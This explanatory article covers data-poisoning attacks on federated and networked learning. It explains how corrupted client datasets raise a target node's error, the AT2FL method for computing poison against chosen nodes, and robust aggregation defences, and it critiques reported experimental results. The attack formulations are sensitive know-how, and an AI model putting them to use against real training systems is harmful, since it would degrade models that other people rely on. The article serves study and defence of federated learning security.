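# Denial-of-service data poisoning in networked federated learning: how corrupted client datasets raise the error at a target node

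## How nodes learn from each other, and what it means to poison one

Federated learning is a family of methods for training machine learning models on data that stay on many separate devices. The devices, which may be phones, sensors or the computers of whole organisations, exchange model parameters instead of the data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the name at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They were thinking of phones whose photos and typed messages were too private or too bulky to upload. In networked federated learning, each device, or node, trains its own model instead of sharing a single one, and keeps it similar to the models of certain neighbours.

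Because nodes exchange models, an attacker who corrupts the data on a few nodes can worsen the predictions of a node whose own data is untouched. The damage depends on how many datasets the attacker corrupts and by how much, where those nodes sit in the network, and how tightly the training ties the models together. The measure of damage is the validation error at one chosen node, called the target node.

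### Training on local data

*Federated Learning* (Jung, 2026), a textbook that treats the subject as optimisation over networks, uses the weather stations of the Finnish Meteorological Institute as its running example. Each data point describes the weather at one station. Its features include the latitude, longitude and time of the measurement, and its label, the quantity to predict, is the day's highest temperature. A model is a rule that turns features into a predicted label. The simplest useful model is the linear model, which predicts $w^T x$, where $x$ is the vector of features and $w$ is a vector of parameters to be chosen.

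Training means choosing $w$. A loss function puts a number on each mistake, often the squared difference between label and prediction, and training looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss over the $m$ points of the training set:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\left(y^{(r)} - w^T x^{(r)}\right)^2$$

A computer usually finds them by gradient descent. It starts from some $w$, works out which direction lowers the loss fastest, takes a small step that way and repeats.

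The training error is the average loss on the training set after training. It tends to understate the error on new data, such as the next day's weather, because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in a small dataset (overfitting). The validation error is the average loss on data points held back from training. A validation error far above the training error is the usual sign of overfitting.

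Even a perfect model has some validation error. Jung works out a simple case in which the labels come from a linear rule with true parameters $\bar w$ plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the features are independent with mean zero and variance one. The expected squared error of a model with parameters $\hat w$ is then

$$\|\bar w - \hat w\|_2^2 + \sigma^2$$

An attacker who pushes $\hat w$ away from $\bar w$ can raise only the first term. Noise causes some error even without an attack, so the damage is the increase in error over a clean run. When the data are noisier, the attacker has to push $\hat w$ further to raise the error by the same percentage.

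### One server, one model

A single phone or weather station often has too few data points for the model it has to train. Pooling everybody's data would help, but then everybody has to hand over their data. Federated averaging, the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues proposed, pools the models instead. A central server coordinates the devices, which the literature then calls clients, and training runs in rounds:

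1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current global model.
2. Each selected client starts from that model and runs several steps of gradient descent on its own data.
3. Each sends back its new parameters. The data stay on the device.
4. The server averages what it receives, and the average becomes the new global model.

In symbols, if client $k$ has $n_k$ data points and the participating clients have $n$ between them, the last step is

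$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^{k}_{t+1}$$

Averaging the parameters of two trained models can produce a bad model if they started from different random parameters. McMahan and colleagues saw this with two digit recognisers trained on separate samples of 600 images each. When they started both recognisers from the same random parameters, the average had a much lower loss on the full training set than either model alone. In federated averaging, all the clients in a round start from the same global model.

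The weights $n_k/n$ give clients with more data more influence, so an attacker who controls a large client has more influence on the model. Jung's version of the algorithm takes a plain average over the selected clients, so a client's size gives no advantage. The server never receives the data, so it cannot check them for wrong labels. McMahan and colleagues listed clients that send corrupted updates among the problems a deployed system would face, but left them outside the scope of their paper. Ten years later, Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) observe in their review, *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, that the distributed design adopted for privacy itself motivates attackers to disrupt the learning.

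With a server, every client ends up with the same parameters. Their validation errors can still differ because each client has its own validation data, but experimenters often report a single accuracy for the global model. On a network, the models may differ too, so it matters more whether we measure one node's error or an average over nodes.

### A network of personal models

A single model for all nodes fits poorly when local conditions differ, so Jung gives each node $i$ its own parameters $w^{(i)}$ and its own local loss $L_i$. The nodes form a federated learning network, a graph whose edges carry positive weights $A_{i,i'}$. An edge means that two nodes can exchange messages and that their data are believed to be similar, with a larger weight for greater similarity. Whoever builds the system chooses the edges, at least in part. For weather stations, joining each one to its nearest neighbours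 on the map is a reasonable guess.

Training then solves one joint problem, which Jung calls generalized total variation minimization, or GTVMin:

$$\min_{w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(n)}} \;\sum_{i} L_i\!\left(w^{(i)}\right) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{\{i,i'\}} A_{i,i'} \left\|w^{(i)} - w^{(i')}\right\|_2^2$$

The first sum adds up the nodes' losses on their own data. The second adds a penalty for each edge, equal to the edge's weight times the squared distance between the parameter vectors of the two nodes it connects. The coupling strength $\alpha$ sets how much these penalties count relative to the local losses.

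With $\alpha = 0$ the price disappears and each node trains alone. With a very large $\alpha$, differences become so expensive that all nodes in a connected network end up with nearly the same model. Two stations are enough to see what happens in between. Strip the model down to a single number with no features, so that a station training alone would simply predict the average of its own temperatures. Say that average is 10 degrees at station A and 16 at station B, and the edge between them has weight 1. Solving GTVMin moves each station's prediction towards the other's by $6\alpha/(1+2\alpha)$ degrees:

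| Coupling strength α | Prediction at A | Prediction at B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 16 |
| 1 | 12 | 14 |
| 10 | 12.86 | 13.14 |
| very large | 13 | 13 |

Whether this helps A depends on why the averages differed. If A had only a few readings and the two places have the same climate, 13 is probably the better forecast. If B's climate is warmer, the change makes A's predictions worse.

For linear models, Jung proves a bound for the favourable case, in which all nodes share the same true parameters. Write $\tilde w^{(i)}$ for the gap between node $i$'s model and the average of all the models, $m_i$ for the size of its dataset and $\varepsilon^{(i)}$ for the noise in its labels. Then

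$$\sum_i \left\|\tilde w^{(i)}\right\|_2^2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda_2\,\alpha}\sum_i \frac{1}{m_i}\left\|\varepsilon^{(i)}\right\|_2^2$$

Here $\lambda_2$, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix, measures how well connected the graph is. It is zero when the network is split into disconnected parts, and adding edges never decreases it. Doubling either $\alpha$ or $\lambda_2$ halves the bound, so a densely connected network needs less coupling to bring its models together. The bound limits only how far the models are from one another, so their average can still be wrong.

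No central computer has to solve GTVMin. In one of Jung's algorithms each node repeatedly takes the models its neighbours last sent, forms their weighted mean $\hat w^{(\mathcal N_i)}$, and updates its own model to

$$w^{(i)} = \arg\min_{w}\; L_i(w) + \alpha\, d^{(i)} \left\|w - \hat w^{(\mathcal N_i)}\right\|_2^2$$

where $d^{(i)}$ is the sum of the node's edge weights. Everything the rest of the network does to node $i$ comes through that one mean. The server form is a close relative. Jung gets to federated averaging by replacing the penalty with a strict requirement that all the models be equal, and draws the system as a star with the server at its centre.

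Many experiments on networks use a simpler scheme that has no $\alpha$. *The Built-In Robustness of Decentralized Federated Averaging to Bad Data* (2025) describes a scheme in which each node trains on its own data for a few passes, sends its parameters to its neighbours, and combines the models it receives to update its own. The weights in that combination play roughly the same role as the coupling strength. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, prove that with suitable averaging weights, and when the poisoned data can disturb training only by a bounded amount, the honest nodes' models become almost identical after enough rounds. In practice, the scheme therefore behaves more like GTVMin with a large $\alpha$ than with a small one.

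### What the attacker can do

The attacker can alter only the local datasets of some nodes, called the compromised nodes. Jung writes the change to a data point as $\tilde x = x + \Delta x$ for the features and $\tilde y = y + \Delta y$ for the label. The compromised nodes still follow the training protocol exactly, so they train on the altered data and send out the resulting model. In GTVMin, the attack replaces the loss $L_i$ at each compromised node with a different loss $\tilde L_i$ and leaves the graph, the weights, $\alpha$ and the losses of all other nodes unchanged.

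The target node is not compromised, and its training and validation data are clean. If its validation error rises above that of an otherwise identical clean run, the cause must have come through its neighbours' models. The compromised node need not be a direct neighbour, because poison can pass along a chain of edges. If the attacker could also alter the target's validation data, the error would no longer measure how well the model predicts real weather.

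This is data poisoning, and it has several forms. An attacker may change only the labels, which is label poisoning, or only the features, which is a clean-label attack. Label flipping is label poisoning for classification, where the label is a category. For example, Peng and colleagues had a compromised node relabel every handwritten digit $b$ as $9-b$, so that a 2 became a 7. Wrong categories can disturb the training steps of softmax regression, a standard linear classifier, only by a bounded amount, and Peng and colleagues rely on this limit. The effect of a wrong temperature label has no such limit if nobody checks the range. An attacker can record a June day in Finland as 500 degrees, and the full error will enter the squared loss.

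In model poisoning, the attacker alters the parameters or updates that a node sends, regardless of the node's data. An attacker who controls a communication link can do this without touching a dataset. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, a 2026 paper, calls model poisoning stronger than data poisoning because the updates don't have to correspond to ordinary training.

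One attack described in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* estimates the honest clients' update and sends an update pointing the opposite way. A model poisoner can always send exactly what poisoned data would have produced, so the worst model poisoning is at least as bad as the worst data poisoning from the same nodes. A defence that fails against altered updates may therefore still work against altered data.

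### Denial of service, and what it denies

A denial-of-service attack on federated learning deprives its target of usable predictions. Messages still arrive and training still finishes, but the resulting model predicts badly. In network security, by contrast, the term usually means flooding a machine with traffic until it stops responding. Jung defines the attack by its effect on one node, whose parameters the attacker nudges towards values with a large loss on the node's local dataset. For federated learning with a server, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, define it as an attack that keeps training from reaching a model of reasonable accuracy.

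Other authors classify the same attack under "availability". *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) does so, and also calls it "Byzantine" and "untargeted". The US standards institute NIST (2025) maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, arranged partly by the attacker's goals and capabilities. GovCIO Media & Research's article on an earlier edition of the taxonomy, *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats*, describes availability poisoning as "indiscriminate degradation of the machine learning model on all samples".

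In a backdoor attack, the attacker instead wants a model that does well on ordinary data but gives a chosen wrong answer whenever the input contains a trigger, such as a particular hour of the day. A successful backdoor can leave the validation error almost unchanged, so validation error, though a good test for denial of service, is a poor test for backdoors.

An attack is usually called "untargeted" when the attacker doesn't care which inputs the model gets wrong. The attacker may still care a great deal about which node has the bad model, so an untargeted attack can have a single target node.

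### Combining models, and counting the bad ones

An aggregation rule determines how a server or node combines the models it receives. The mean, weighted or plain, is the standard choice, but a single extreme value can shift it by any amount. Suppose five neighbours each send a one-number model, with values 11, 12, 12, 13 and 40. Their mean is 17.6, far from any of the first four values. The trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest values before averaging, which gives 12.3 if one value is removed from each end. For models with many parameters, a node can trim and average each parameter separately. Trimming offers only limited protection, partly because a poisoned model need not be extreme.

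How many of the received models are bad depends on where one counts. Peng and colleagues use two rates. The global contamination rate is the fraction of all nodes in the network that are compromised. For the local contamination rate, take each honest node in turn, work out what fraction of its neighbourhood is compromised, counting the node itself as part of the neighbourhood, and keep the largest fraction found:

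$$\delta = 1 - \frac{R}{W}, \qquad \delta_{\max} = \max_{i\ \text{honest}} \left(1 - \frac{R_i}{N_i}\right)$$

Here $R$ of the $W$ nodes in the network are honest, and node $i$'s neighbourhood contains $N_i$ nodes, of which $R_i$ are honest.

When every node has an edge to every other, the two rates are equal. They differ on the fan graph, one of the networks in Peng and colleagues' experiments. Nine honest nodes form a line, and a tenth, compromised node has an edge to each of them. The global rate is 1/10. An honest node at the end of the line has a neighbourhood of three: itself, one honest neighbour and the compromised node. Its local rate is therefore 1/3.

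The local rate describes the worst-placed honest node, which may not be the target. A target in the middle of the same line has two honest neighbours, which lowers the compromised share of its neighbourhood to 1/4. On other graphs, a target with no compromised neighbours can still receive models shifted by poisoned data, through the honest nodes in between.

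## Poison computed to harm chosen nodes in multi-task learning

Federated multi-task learning estimates the similarities between nodes during training, whereas in GTVMin whoever builds the network sets them beforehand. It treats each node's prediction problem as a separate task, fits a model to each, and shares information between related tasks. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Federated Machine Learning*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2020) worked out how an attacker could compute poisoned data for such a system, choosing freely which nodes to poison and which to harm. Among early experiments on federated learning, theirs come closest to measuring what happens to a target whose own data is clean.

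### The relation matrix

Write the nodes' parameter vectors as the columns of a matrix $W = [w_1, \dots, w_m]$. Training then solves

$$\min_{W,\,\Omega}\; \sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n_\ell} L_\ell\!\left(w_\ell^T x_\ell^i,\, y_\ell^i\right) + \lambda_1 \operatorname{tr}\!\left(W\Omega W^T\right) + \lambda_2 \|W\|_F^2$$

The double sum is the loss on local data, and the last term discourages large parameters. The middle term couples the nodes through $\Omega$ (omega), a matrix with one entry for every pair of nodes. The number $\lambda_1$ sets the strength of this coupling, much as $\alpha$ does in GTVMin. GTVMin is the special case where $\lambda_2$ is zero and $\Omega$ stays fixed at the graph's Laplacian matrix. The middle term then becomes the weighted sum of squared differences between neighbours' models.

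In multi-task learning, $\Omega$ changes during training. The nodes improve their models on their own data for a while, then a central computer updates $\Omega$ using only their models. Sun and colleagues treat $\Omega$ as a table of correlations, in which a large entry $\Omega(t,s)$ means that nodes $t$ and $s$ are closely related.

### An attack with training inside it

The attacker adds new data points to some nodes, the sources, in order to harm other nodes or the same ones, the targets. Let $D_t$ be the clean data of target $t$ and $\hat D_s$ the points injected at source $s$. The attacker's problem is

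$$\max_{\hat D_s,\; s \in \mathcal N_{\text{sou}}} \;\sum_{t \in \mathcal N_{\text{tar}}} L_t(D_t, w_t) \quad \text{where } W, \Omega \text{ result from training on } D_\ell \cup \hat D_\ell \text{ at every node } \ell$$

Computing the poison is an optimization problem with two levels. On the lower level, the network trains as usual on its data, including any injected points. On the upper level, the attacker chooses those points to maximize the targets' loss after training. No formula gives this loss directly in terms of the injected points, because it depends on the result of a whole training run.

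Sun and colleagues' algorithm, AT2FL (short for "attack on federated learning"), therefore alternates between the levels. The network takes a training step on the clean and injected data. The algorithm then shifts the features of each injected point slightly in the direction that raises the targets' loss, keeping the labels fixed and capping the length of the feature vector. After a few rounds it settles at a local optimum, which may not be the most damaging attack possible.

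The direction of each shift comes from the chain rule. An injected point $\hat x_s^i$ changes the target's parameters $w_t$, and these change the target's loss. For squared loss on one of the target's own data points $(x_t, y_t)$, the published gradient is

$$\nabla_{\hat x_s^i} L_t = 2\left(w_t^T x_t - y_t\right) x_t \cdot \Delta\hat\alpha_s^i\; \Omega(t,s)$$

Everything before the dot describes how wrong the target's model already is on this point and which change of parameters would make it worse. The quantity $\Delta\hat\alpha_s^i$ is the latest change in the weight that training gives to the injected point at the source. The last factor is the relation between the two nodes. If it is zero, no adjustment of the data at $s$ raises the loss at $t$. If it is small, the attacker needs a much larger change at $s$ for the same effect at $t$, and the cap on feature length rules out very large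 changes.

A Laplacian has a zero wherever two nodes share no edge. But solving the training problem exactly as written above replaces this last factor with an entry of the inverse of $\Omega + (\lambda_2/\lambda_1) I$, which can be non-zero even for nodes without a common edge. Poison can therefore still travel between them along a chain of other nodes.

The formula contains the target's own data points and labels, which federated learning is supposed to keep private. The attacker in these experiments is therefore very well informed, and a real attacker would probably do less damage with the same number of poisoned points.

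### Direct, indirect and hybrid attacks

In a direct attack, the sources and the targets are the same nodes. For example, the attacker might feed fake sensor readings to the phones whose predictions it wants to spoil. In an indirect attack, no node is both source and target, so the poison can harm the targets only through the models. A hybrid attack poisons some of the targets and some other nodes.

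Sun and colleagues tested all three on linear models, using four collections of data:

- endoscopy images from 6 clinics, which the model sorts into healthy and diseased;
- phone motion data from 30 people, where the model has to tell sitting from other activities;
- radar data from 29 regions, some of it showing landmines;
- biomedical measurements from 42 people with Parkinson's disease, used to predict two symptom scores, "total" and "motor".

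In every experiment they picked half the nodes at random as targets and poisoned an equal number of sources, injecting points equal to 20% of each source's clean data. For the hybrid attack they drew the sources at random from all the nodes. As a baseline, they injected the same amount of randomly chosen data. The results below are averages over ten runs. The first three rows give the percentage of wrong classifications, and the last two give the root mean squared error (RMSE).

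| Data | Clean | Random, direct | Random, indirect | Computed, direct | Computed, indirect | Computed, hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endoscopy | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 28.6 | 7.3 | 16.2 |
| Human activity | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 29.4 | 3.4 | 17.8 |
| Landmine | 5.7 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 13.6 | 7.4 | 9.6 |
| Parkinson, total | 6.3 | 13.7 | 6.6 | 44.9 | 7.8 | 22.0 |
| Parkinson, motor | 4.1 | 11.5 | 5.0 | 33.0 | 6.9 | 17.0 |

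Direct attacks quadruple the error on the endoscopy data and raise it elevenfold on the activity data. On the landmine data, indirect attacks add about a fifth as much error as direct attacks do, and on the other data they add between 2% and 10% as much.

Some of these indirect effects may not be real. On the endoscopy data, the error rises by 0.4 percentage points, less than the standard error of either figure. The landmine result is much firmer, with a rise of 1.7 points against standard errors of 0.3 and 0.4. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2021), who published the study under the same title in the IEEE Internet of Things Journal, described the model in their abstract as "sensitive to both poisoning attacks". I would put less weight on that claim for indirect attacks than for direct ones.

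The table supports it far better for direct attacks.

For the Parkinson data, the damage also looks smaller in RMSE than in mean squared error, the loss that training minimises. An indirect attack raises the RMSE for the total score by 23% and the mean squared error by about 52%.

Sun and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to $\Omega$. Sources and targets are highly correlated in the landmine data and less so in the Parkinson data. In the endoscopy data, the entries of $\Omega$ are low, and each clinic can learn a good classifier without help. The motor score fits this explanation less well because its RMSE rises by two thirds under an indirect attack, a larger relative increase than for landmines, though the uncertainty is large.

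In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Task Relationship Learning*, Zhao, An and colleagues (2018) had already attacked ordinary multi-task learning, where all the data sit in one place. They found that the tasks under attack were always strongly correlated, and suggested that defenders could use this as a clue. Acting on that clue has a drawback, because honest nodes learn most from the tasks they are strongly correlated with.

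The random baselines separate the effect of bad data from the effect of choosing it well. Random points placed directly on the targets add less than one percentage point of error in the classification tasks but more than double the RMSE in the Parkinson tasks. The loss functions probably account for much of this difference, because the classifiers' hinge loss, unlike squared loss, limits how much a single point of a given norm can shift the parameters.

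Computing the poison can also make up for having no access to the target nodes. On the landmine data, computed poison on other nodes harms the targets more (7.4%) than random data on the targets themselves (6.0%).

The hybrid results are close to halfway between the direct and indirect ones, usually slightly below. Sources are drawn at random from all nodes, so about half the targets are poisoned. The average would fall near halfway if the attack harmed those targets about as much as a direct attack does and harmed the rest little. Sun and colleagues report errors for the targets as a group, so their figures cannot confirm this for individual nodes.

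Sun and colleagues also varied the amount of data injected per source from zero to 40% of the clean data. Damage generally grew with the amount, and direct attacks remained more harmful than indirect ones. On the endoscopy data, indirect attacks had almost no effect at any amount. In one dataset, the error fell slightly once the injected share passed 10%. They attribute this drop to the attack maximising the loss on the targets' training data, while the experiment measures error on test data.

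Sun and colleagues poisoned half the nodes in every experiment, so the results do not show how much damage one or two poisoned nodes would do. They also kept the coupling fixed at $\lambda_1 = 0.001$, although stronger coupling might have made the indirect attacks more damaging, and they did not test any defences.

### One poisoned client out of six

A later master's thesis at the University of Zurich, *Attack Strategies and Robustness Certification in Decentralized FMTL Systems* (Wang, 2025), comes closer to the single-node question, because Wang poisoned one client and reported each client's error separately. The network had six clients in two groups of three. In one experiment, one group classified photos of animals and the other photos of vehicles, all from the CIFAR-10 collection. In another, which used the CelebA collection of celebrity faces, one group predicted attributes such as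 smiling and the other located the eyes, nose and mouth.

Each client's model in this system has a backbone, which turns an image into features, and a head, which turns the features into a prediction. The heads stay private, and there is no $\Omega$. The clients in each of the two groups average their backbones. The group leaders then exchange backbone updates and combine them using a rule meant to reduce conflicts between tasks. Damage can therefore travel by a short route within a group or a longer one between groups.

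Wang poisoned one client in the animal group. The table shows the relative change in the F1 score, which measures classification quality by combining precision and recall.

| Attack | Poisoned client | Its two group peers | Other group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random label flipping | −93% | +2% and −1% | about 1% either way |
| Reversing the client's update | −14% | −9% and −9% | about 1% or less |
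| Multiplying the update by five | −77% | −6% and −7% | about 1% or less |

Label flipping cut the F1 score of the client with the wrong labels from 0.77 to 0.05 and barely affected its peers. The same happened on the face data. More selective poisoning did less harm everywhere. When Wang relabelled only the cats as dogs, the poisoned client's F1 score fell by 18% and its peers' scores did not fall. A mosaic patch over 9% of each training image did almost no harm, while one over 64% harmed only the poisoned client.

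The two attacks that altered the update itself, which are model poisoning, did affect the peers on both image collections. The private head likely explains the difference from wrong labels. Wrong labels can do much of their damage in that head, which no other client receives, while a reversed or enlarged backbone update enters the group's average directly.

Damage at the exchange between leaders could still reach both groups. When Wang doubled the update that this exchange produces, F1 scores on CIFAR-10 fell by about a quarter in the animal group and a fifth in the vehicle group. An ordinary client, however, has no access to that step.

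Wang ran each attack only once per image collection, so small changes, such as one or two per cent, mean little. In the label-flipping run, the loss of one client in the vehicle group fell by 22%, which poison in another group can hardly have caused. A drop of 93% is far outside that kind of variation.

The thesis also includes a simplified adaptation of AT2FL. It nudges each image in the poisoned client's first eight small batches once, in the direction that raises that client's own loss. It does not target another node or use a relation matrix. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned client's F1 score fell by 12%, while its peers' scores rose by 5% on average. Wang regards this gain as a side effect of the measures needed to keep training stable. Stronger settings made training break down. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether the original two-level attack would work in a decentralised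 network.

### Defences for multi-task networks

*Byzantine Resilient Federated Multi-Task Representation Learning* (Le and Moothedath, 2025) defends a similar design that has a shared backbone and private heads but uses a central server. The server combines the models it receives using either the geometric median or Krum instead of the mean. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the received models. Krum selects the received model closest to its nearest neighbors, and requires the number of malicious clients in advance.

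In the tests, the malicious clients added random noise to the backbones they sent, which is model poisoning. The figures are test accuracies averaged over all clients.

| Data and malicious clients | No attack | Attack, no defence | Geometric median | Krum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 20 of 100 | 87.7% | 52.1% | 72.9% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 of 1,000 | 80.8% | 58.2% | 75.9% | 72.8% |
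| Handwriting, 50 of 150 | 76.6% | 35.3% | 55.3% | 54.1% |

Both rules recover a good part of the loss, but when a third of the clients are malicious, accuracy stays more than 20 points below normal. Le and Moothedath conclude from the two CIFAR-10 rows that a smaller malicious share does less harm. That is plausible, but the total number of clients also changed tenfold between the rows. The results are averaged over all clients, so they don't show whether some remained badly damaged.

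Private heads help even without a robust rule. In the first CIFAR-10 setting, the same kind of noise cut the accuracy of ordinary federated averaging by two thirds, from 40.1% to 13.4%, but cut the accuracy of the design with private heads by about two fifths.

A defence that protects each node individually has to let the node judge its neighbours for itself. Many multi-task methods do this by having a node give more weight to neighbours whose parameters are close to its own. *Byzantine Resilient Distributed Multi-Task Learning* (Li, Abbas and Koutsoukos, 2020) shows that this is unsafe. An attacker can send a model almost identical to the target's, gain a large weight, and then steer the target step by step towards a bad model.

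Their alternative is to test each neighbour's model on the node's own data. If $r_k(\theta_l)$ is the loss of neighbour $l$'s model on node $k$'s data, node $k$ uses the weights

$$a_{lk} = \frac{r_k(\theta_l)^{-1}}{\sum_{p} r_k(\theta_p)^{-1}} \quad \text{if } r_k(\theta_l) \le r_k(\theta_k), \qquad a_{lk} = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

where the sum runs over the models that pass the test, the node's own included. For a convex loss, the loss of a weighted mean of models is never larger than the weighted mean of their losses. Every model in the mean does at least as well as the node's own, so the result does too. This holds however many neighbours are malicious, and whether they poisoned their data or their models.

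Li and colleagues tested the rule on the same 30-person activity data that Sun and colleagues used, but with all six activities to classify. Even when 29 of the 30 nodes were malicious, the one honest node did as well as it would have done alone. However, the malicious nodes sent small random numbers as parameters, which are much easier to spot than poison computed against a chosen target.

The guarantee also concerns the expected loss on the node's data distribution, which a node can only estimate from the data it has. The nodes with the fewest data points can therefore check their neighbours least reliably, though they also have the most to gain from them.

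## Temperature forecasts with one, three or five poisoned regions out of nine

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Federated Learning for Temperature Forecasting*, Chichifoi, Merizzi and Colajanni (2025) trained one weather model across nine regions of Europe. Unlike Sun and colleagues, they varied the number of poisoned datasets, corrupting one, three or five of the nine. Some of their reported numbers are inconsistent with each other or with simple arithmetic, so the results need checking before anyone relies on them.

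### Nine regions, one forecaster

The data come from CERRA, a reanalysis that reconstructs past European weather by combining observations with a weather model. Chichifoi and colleagues used the air temperature two metres above the ground, at three-hour intervals from 2015 to 2020. They divided the map into a three-by-three grid of tiles and treated each tile as one client's private data. Each tile has 64 × 64 pixels and is about 350 km wide at CERRA's resolution of 5.5 km.

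Each client trains a U-Net, a neural network that compresses an image in stages and then builds a new image of the original size. It takes the current temperature map and the one from three hours earlier as input and predicts the map three hours ahead. A server combines the nine networks by federated averaging, so all regions share one model and there is no coupling strength to vary.

Training ran for ten rounds, with ten passes over the local data in each. The paper's methods section lists five rounds of two passes, but with only rounds 0 to 4, an attack starting at round 5 would never have begun.

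Without an attack, the model's mean squared error is 4.12, which corresponds to a typical error of about 2 K (2 °C). All errors are averages over the nine regions, including the poisoned ones, and Chichifoi and colleagues report no repeated runs.

### A cold bias and a hot patch

Both attacks alter only the labels, which here are the temperature maps the network is trained to predict. In the bias attack, the poisoned clients subtract 2 K from every pixel of every target map. Chichifoi and colleagues imagine an attacker who does this to hide a warming trend.

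In the patch attack, the poisoned clients overwrite a 20 × 20 pixel square in the top-left corner of each target map with the highest temperature on the model's scale, about 45 °C. The square covers a little over 9% of the map. Every poisoned client uses the same corner, so their errors reinforce each other when the server averages the models.

The table shows the mean squared error for each attack, depending on when the poisoning began.

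| Poisoned regions | Bias, from round 0 | Bias, from round 5 | Patch, from round 0 | Patch, from round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 9 | 7.74 | 4.46 | 4.27 | 4.46 |
| 3 of 9 | 8.60 | 7.60 | 4.74 | 4.76 |
| 5 of 9 | 8.25 | 7.00 | 22.17 | 20.10 |

At face value, the two attacks behave in opposite ways. The bias attack saturates, with one poisoned region nearly doubling the error and four more adding little. Some ceiling is expected, because a model that fully learned the 2 K shift would have an error of about 4.12 + 2² = 8.12.

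The effect of the patch attack looks more like a threshold. One or three poisoned regions barely raise the error, while five raise it more than fivefold. If the forecast shifted in proportion to the poisoned share, the added squared error would grow with the square of that share, and five regions would add about 2.8 times as much error as three, but the reported ratio is 29. Chichifoi and colleagues put the threshold near half of the clients. No run used four regions, so the threshold could be anywhere between three and five.

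How much worse the patch attack is than the bias attack depends on the error measure. With five regions poisoned from the start, the patch attack's mean squared error is 2.7 times that of the bias attack, but its mean absolute error is only 11% higher (2.58 K against 2.32 K). Squaring gives great weight to very large errors, and the patch attack produces a few of these in one corner of the map. The bias attack makes the forecast 2 K too cold everywhere, so a user outside that corner might prefer the patch attack.

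### One region should not be able to do this

The saturation result depends on the claim that a single biased region can lower temperatures across the whole forecast. Chichifoi and colleagues report a mean bias of −1.88 K with one such region, which they attribute to the server averaging in the same bias every round until it dominates the model.

A small calculation shows why this is hard to accept. Let $b_t$ be the shared model's bias after round $t$. Suppose that local training moves each client's bias a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the value its labels demand, which is −2 K for the $k$ poisoned clients and zero for the others. If the server gives all nine clients equal weight, then

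$$b_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,b_t - \eta\,\frac{2k}{9}$$

The bias settles at $-2k/9$ for any value of $\eta$. With one poisoned client, it is −0.22 K, less than an eighth of the reported figure. It doesn't grow further because the updates from the eight honest clients counteract it in every round.

Equal weights are a reasonable assumption here because Flower, the software framework that Chichifoi and colleagues used, weights clients by their number of examples by default, and the tiles have the same size and cover the same dates.

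A U-Net, unlike a single number, might identify the poisoned region by its coastline or mountains and cool only that region's forecasts. A 2 K drop in one region out of nine would also give an average shift of −0.22 K. For the average to reach −1.88 K, forecasts for the other eight regions would have to be almost 2 K too cold as well, even though each of those regions trains on correct temperatures in every round.

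A mistake in the experiment seems more likely. If the shifted labels reached all the clients, or if the evaluation used a poisoned client's own model instead of the shared one, the bias would be close to −2 K however many regions the attacker controlled. Both explanations are guesses, and neither accounts for the trimmed mean results.

### Trimming that works too well, then far too badly

Chichifoi and colleagues repeated the attacks from round 0 with a trimmed mean and a trim ratio of 0.2. They probably used the function in Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.fedtrimmedavg* (2025) or an equivalent one. This function multiplies the trim ratio by the number of clients and rounds down to get the number of values to discard from each end. With nine clients, it discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter and takes the unweighted average of the other seven.

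Trimming one value from each end should remove the value from a single biased region, but it cannot remove all the values from five. If the honest regions agree with each other, five biased regions leave four biased values among the seven that remain, and the average bias is −1.14 K. The predicted error for each run is the clean error plus the square of the expected bias. The clean error is 4.12 for plain averaging and 4.39 for the trimmed mean.

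| Biased regions | Plain mean, expected | Plain mean, reported | Trimmed mean, expected | Trimmed mean, reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 9 | 4.17 | 7.74 | 4.39 | 4.68 |
| 3 of 9 | 4.57 | 8.60 | 4.72 | 4.30 |
| 5 of 9 | 5.36 | 8.25 | 5.70 | 4.35 |

Plain averaging does much worse than expected in all three runs. The trimmed mean does better than expected against three and five biased regions, and in both cases its error is slightly below that of its own clean run. The expected values are rough, since a biased region may send extreme values for some parameters and ordinary ones for others. But with five biased regions, at least three of the seven values left for each parameter come from them. Chichifoi and colleagues argue that trimming excludes the biased updates because they are outliers, but it can exclude only two values per parameter, so it cannot exclude all five.

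Against the patch attack, the trimmed mean gave errors of 15.8 with one poisoned region, 33.4 with three and 22.4 with five. Plain averaging stayed close to its clean error with one and three. Chichifoi and colleagues suggest that regional climates differ so much that a patched model does not look unusual, so the trimmed mean discards honest models instead. Trimming does remove honest but unusual nodes, and this could well make the defence useless here.

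Keeping patched values and discarding honest ones can hardly make the defence this harmful, though. When the rule keeps a patched client's value and discards two honest ones, that client's weight rises only from 1/9 to 1/7, so three patched clients can have at most 3/7 of the weight, or 43%. Under plain averaging, five patched clients had 56% of the weight and produced an error of 22.2, well below the 33.4 reported for three under trimming. Losing two honest values per parameter does not raise the error much by itself either, since the trimmed mean's error without poisoning is 4.39.

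### A duplicated row

The two runs with one region poisoned from round 5 have the same mean squared error, 4.462, although one used the bias attack and the other the patch. Their RMSE, mean absolute error and a measure of image similarity also match to three decimals, and only the bias of their forecasts differs.

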